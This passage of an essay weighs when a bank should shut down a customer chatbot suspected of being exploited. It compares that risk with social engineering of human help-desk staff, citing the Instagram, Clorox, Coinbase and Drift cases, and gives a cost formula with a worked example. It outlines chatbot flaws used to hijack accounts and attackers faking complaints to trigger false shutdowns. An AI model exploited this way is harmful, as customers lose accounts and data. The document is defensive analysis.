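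These cases are strong evidence that people can be the weak point, but only the Coinbase case involved customer support. The Clorox desk served the company's own employees, so switching off a customer chatbot would not increase its calls. The bank should keep its customer support and employee help desks separate, so that an employee hurrying through a queue of customers cannot reset a colleague's password.

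### One flaw many times, or one large mistake

Anyone who learns the right request can exploit a chatbot flaw at any hour and in many conversations at once. A person who deceives staff needs a separate conversation for each attempt. At the bank, where an employee handles ten contacts an hour, a caller could make about ten attempts an hour. An employee who becomes suspicious can also warn the others, whereas the faulty check at Meta treated every request the same way.

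An employee may have much more authority than a chatbot. Clorox attributes $380 million in losses to a few telephone calls. The hijacking of 20,225 Instagram accounts would have to cost nearly $19,000 an account to match that sum. The comparison is rough, because Clorox still has to prove its claim and nobody has published the total cost of the Instagram attack.

Once engineers add a missing check to a chatbot, the check applies to every later conversation, whereas a company has to train each new employee and keep testing the old ones. Unlike an employee, a chatbot also can't be bribed. But a company can move staff to written procedures in an afternoon if the software fails, and it can require a second employee to approve risky changes.

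Some protections work whether a customer asks a chatbot or a person. The people who published the Instagram attack said that it failed against accounts with multi-factor authentication. The bank could require customers to confirm any change of email address or telephone number through the old address or number. This protection fails if staff can waive it for a caller who sounds convincing, so exceptions should require a branch visit or a second approval.

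### When to switch off

A company can decide by comparing costs per hour. Switching off is worthwhile if

p × a × v × f > C + r.

On the left is the harm that the shutdown would prevent:

- p is the probability that attackers are really using a flaw in the chatbot,
- a is the number of accounts they would take over in an hour,
- v is the average loss per account,
- f is the share of this harm that a shutdown would prevent.

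On the right, C is the cost of an hour without the chatbot, and r is the extra loss expected at the help desk because some attackers will try there next and tired staff will make more mistakes.

Suppose the bank's staff see several strange changes of address and think it equally likely that they are an attack or a harmless fault, so p is 50%. They assume that a real attack would take 20 accounts an hour, at an average loss of $1,500, and that a shutdown would prevent 90% of this. The expected harm prevented is

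0.5 × 20 × $1,500 × 0.9 = $13,500 an hour.

The chatbot normally resolves 600 contacts an hour. If each costs $3 in staff time and an assumed $5 in delays and lost business, C is $4,800. Of those customers, 150 want a change to their account. If one in 5,000 of these requests comes from a fraudster who deceives the staff and causes a $10,000 loss, r is $300. The right side comes to $5,100, so the bank should switch the chatbot off.

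All these numbers are guesses except the $3 and the bank example's 600 and 150. The table shows how much each quantity would have to change to reverse the decision if the others stayed the same.

| Quantity | Assumed | The bank should keep the chatbot on if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a real attack (p) | 50% | below 19% |
| Accounts taken over per hour (a) | 20 | below 8 |
| Loss per account (v) | $1,500 | below $567 |
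| Share of harm prevented (f) | 90% | below 34% |
| Cost of an hour without the chatbot (C) | $4,800 | above $13,200 |
| Added loss at the help desk (r) | $300 | above $8,700 |

The result depends mostly on the probability of a real attack. The cost of staff and delays would have to almost triple to change the result, and the bank can estimate that cost in advance. The probability could be 5% after one vague complaint and close to 100% after staff find a password reset sent to a stranger. It is also the estimate that staff can improve fastest, by checking the logs for ten minutes.

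The help-desk risk is small only because the example limits the loss to $10,000 per deception. If the bank let temporary staff copy any customer's record, a one in 20,000 chance per hour of a loss as large as Coinbase's lower estimate would add $9,000 an hour to the expected loss, enough to reverse the decision. Temporary staff should therefore see only the record of the customer they are helping.

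If attackers have already stolen tokens, as at Drift, f may be much lower. If f is 10%, a shutdown would prevent only $1,500 of harm an hour, and the bank would do better to revoke the tokens and leave the chatbot running. It might still take the chatbot offline later so engineers can examine it, as Salesloft did.

The bank could also disable only account actions. Staff would then receive 150 contacts an hour instead of 600, so C falls to $1,200 and the right side to $1,500. If disabling them prevents the same 90% of the harm, it is worthwhile once p exceeds 6%. The bank can therefore revoke the chatbot's permission to change accounts on a fairly weak suspicion, and wait for better evidence before disabling the rest.

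A full shutdown costs $3,600 an hour more. At a 50% probability of attack, it has to prevent at least 24 percentage points more of the harm to justify the extra cost. It may well do so while nobody knows where the fault is, because attackers could be reading customer data as well as changing accounts. Once staff have traced the fault to one tool, the bank can restore everything else.

Staff should repeat the calculation as they learn more and as the queue grows, because an hour without the chatbot does more harm when customers have already waited two hours. They should look for evidence that an outsider cannot easily fake. Otherwise an attacker could get the bank to switch off its chatbot with a few invented complaints. This would be a form of denial of service, similar to provoking false stops in a guard model.
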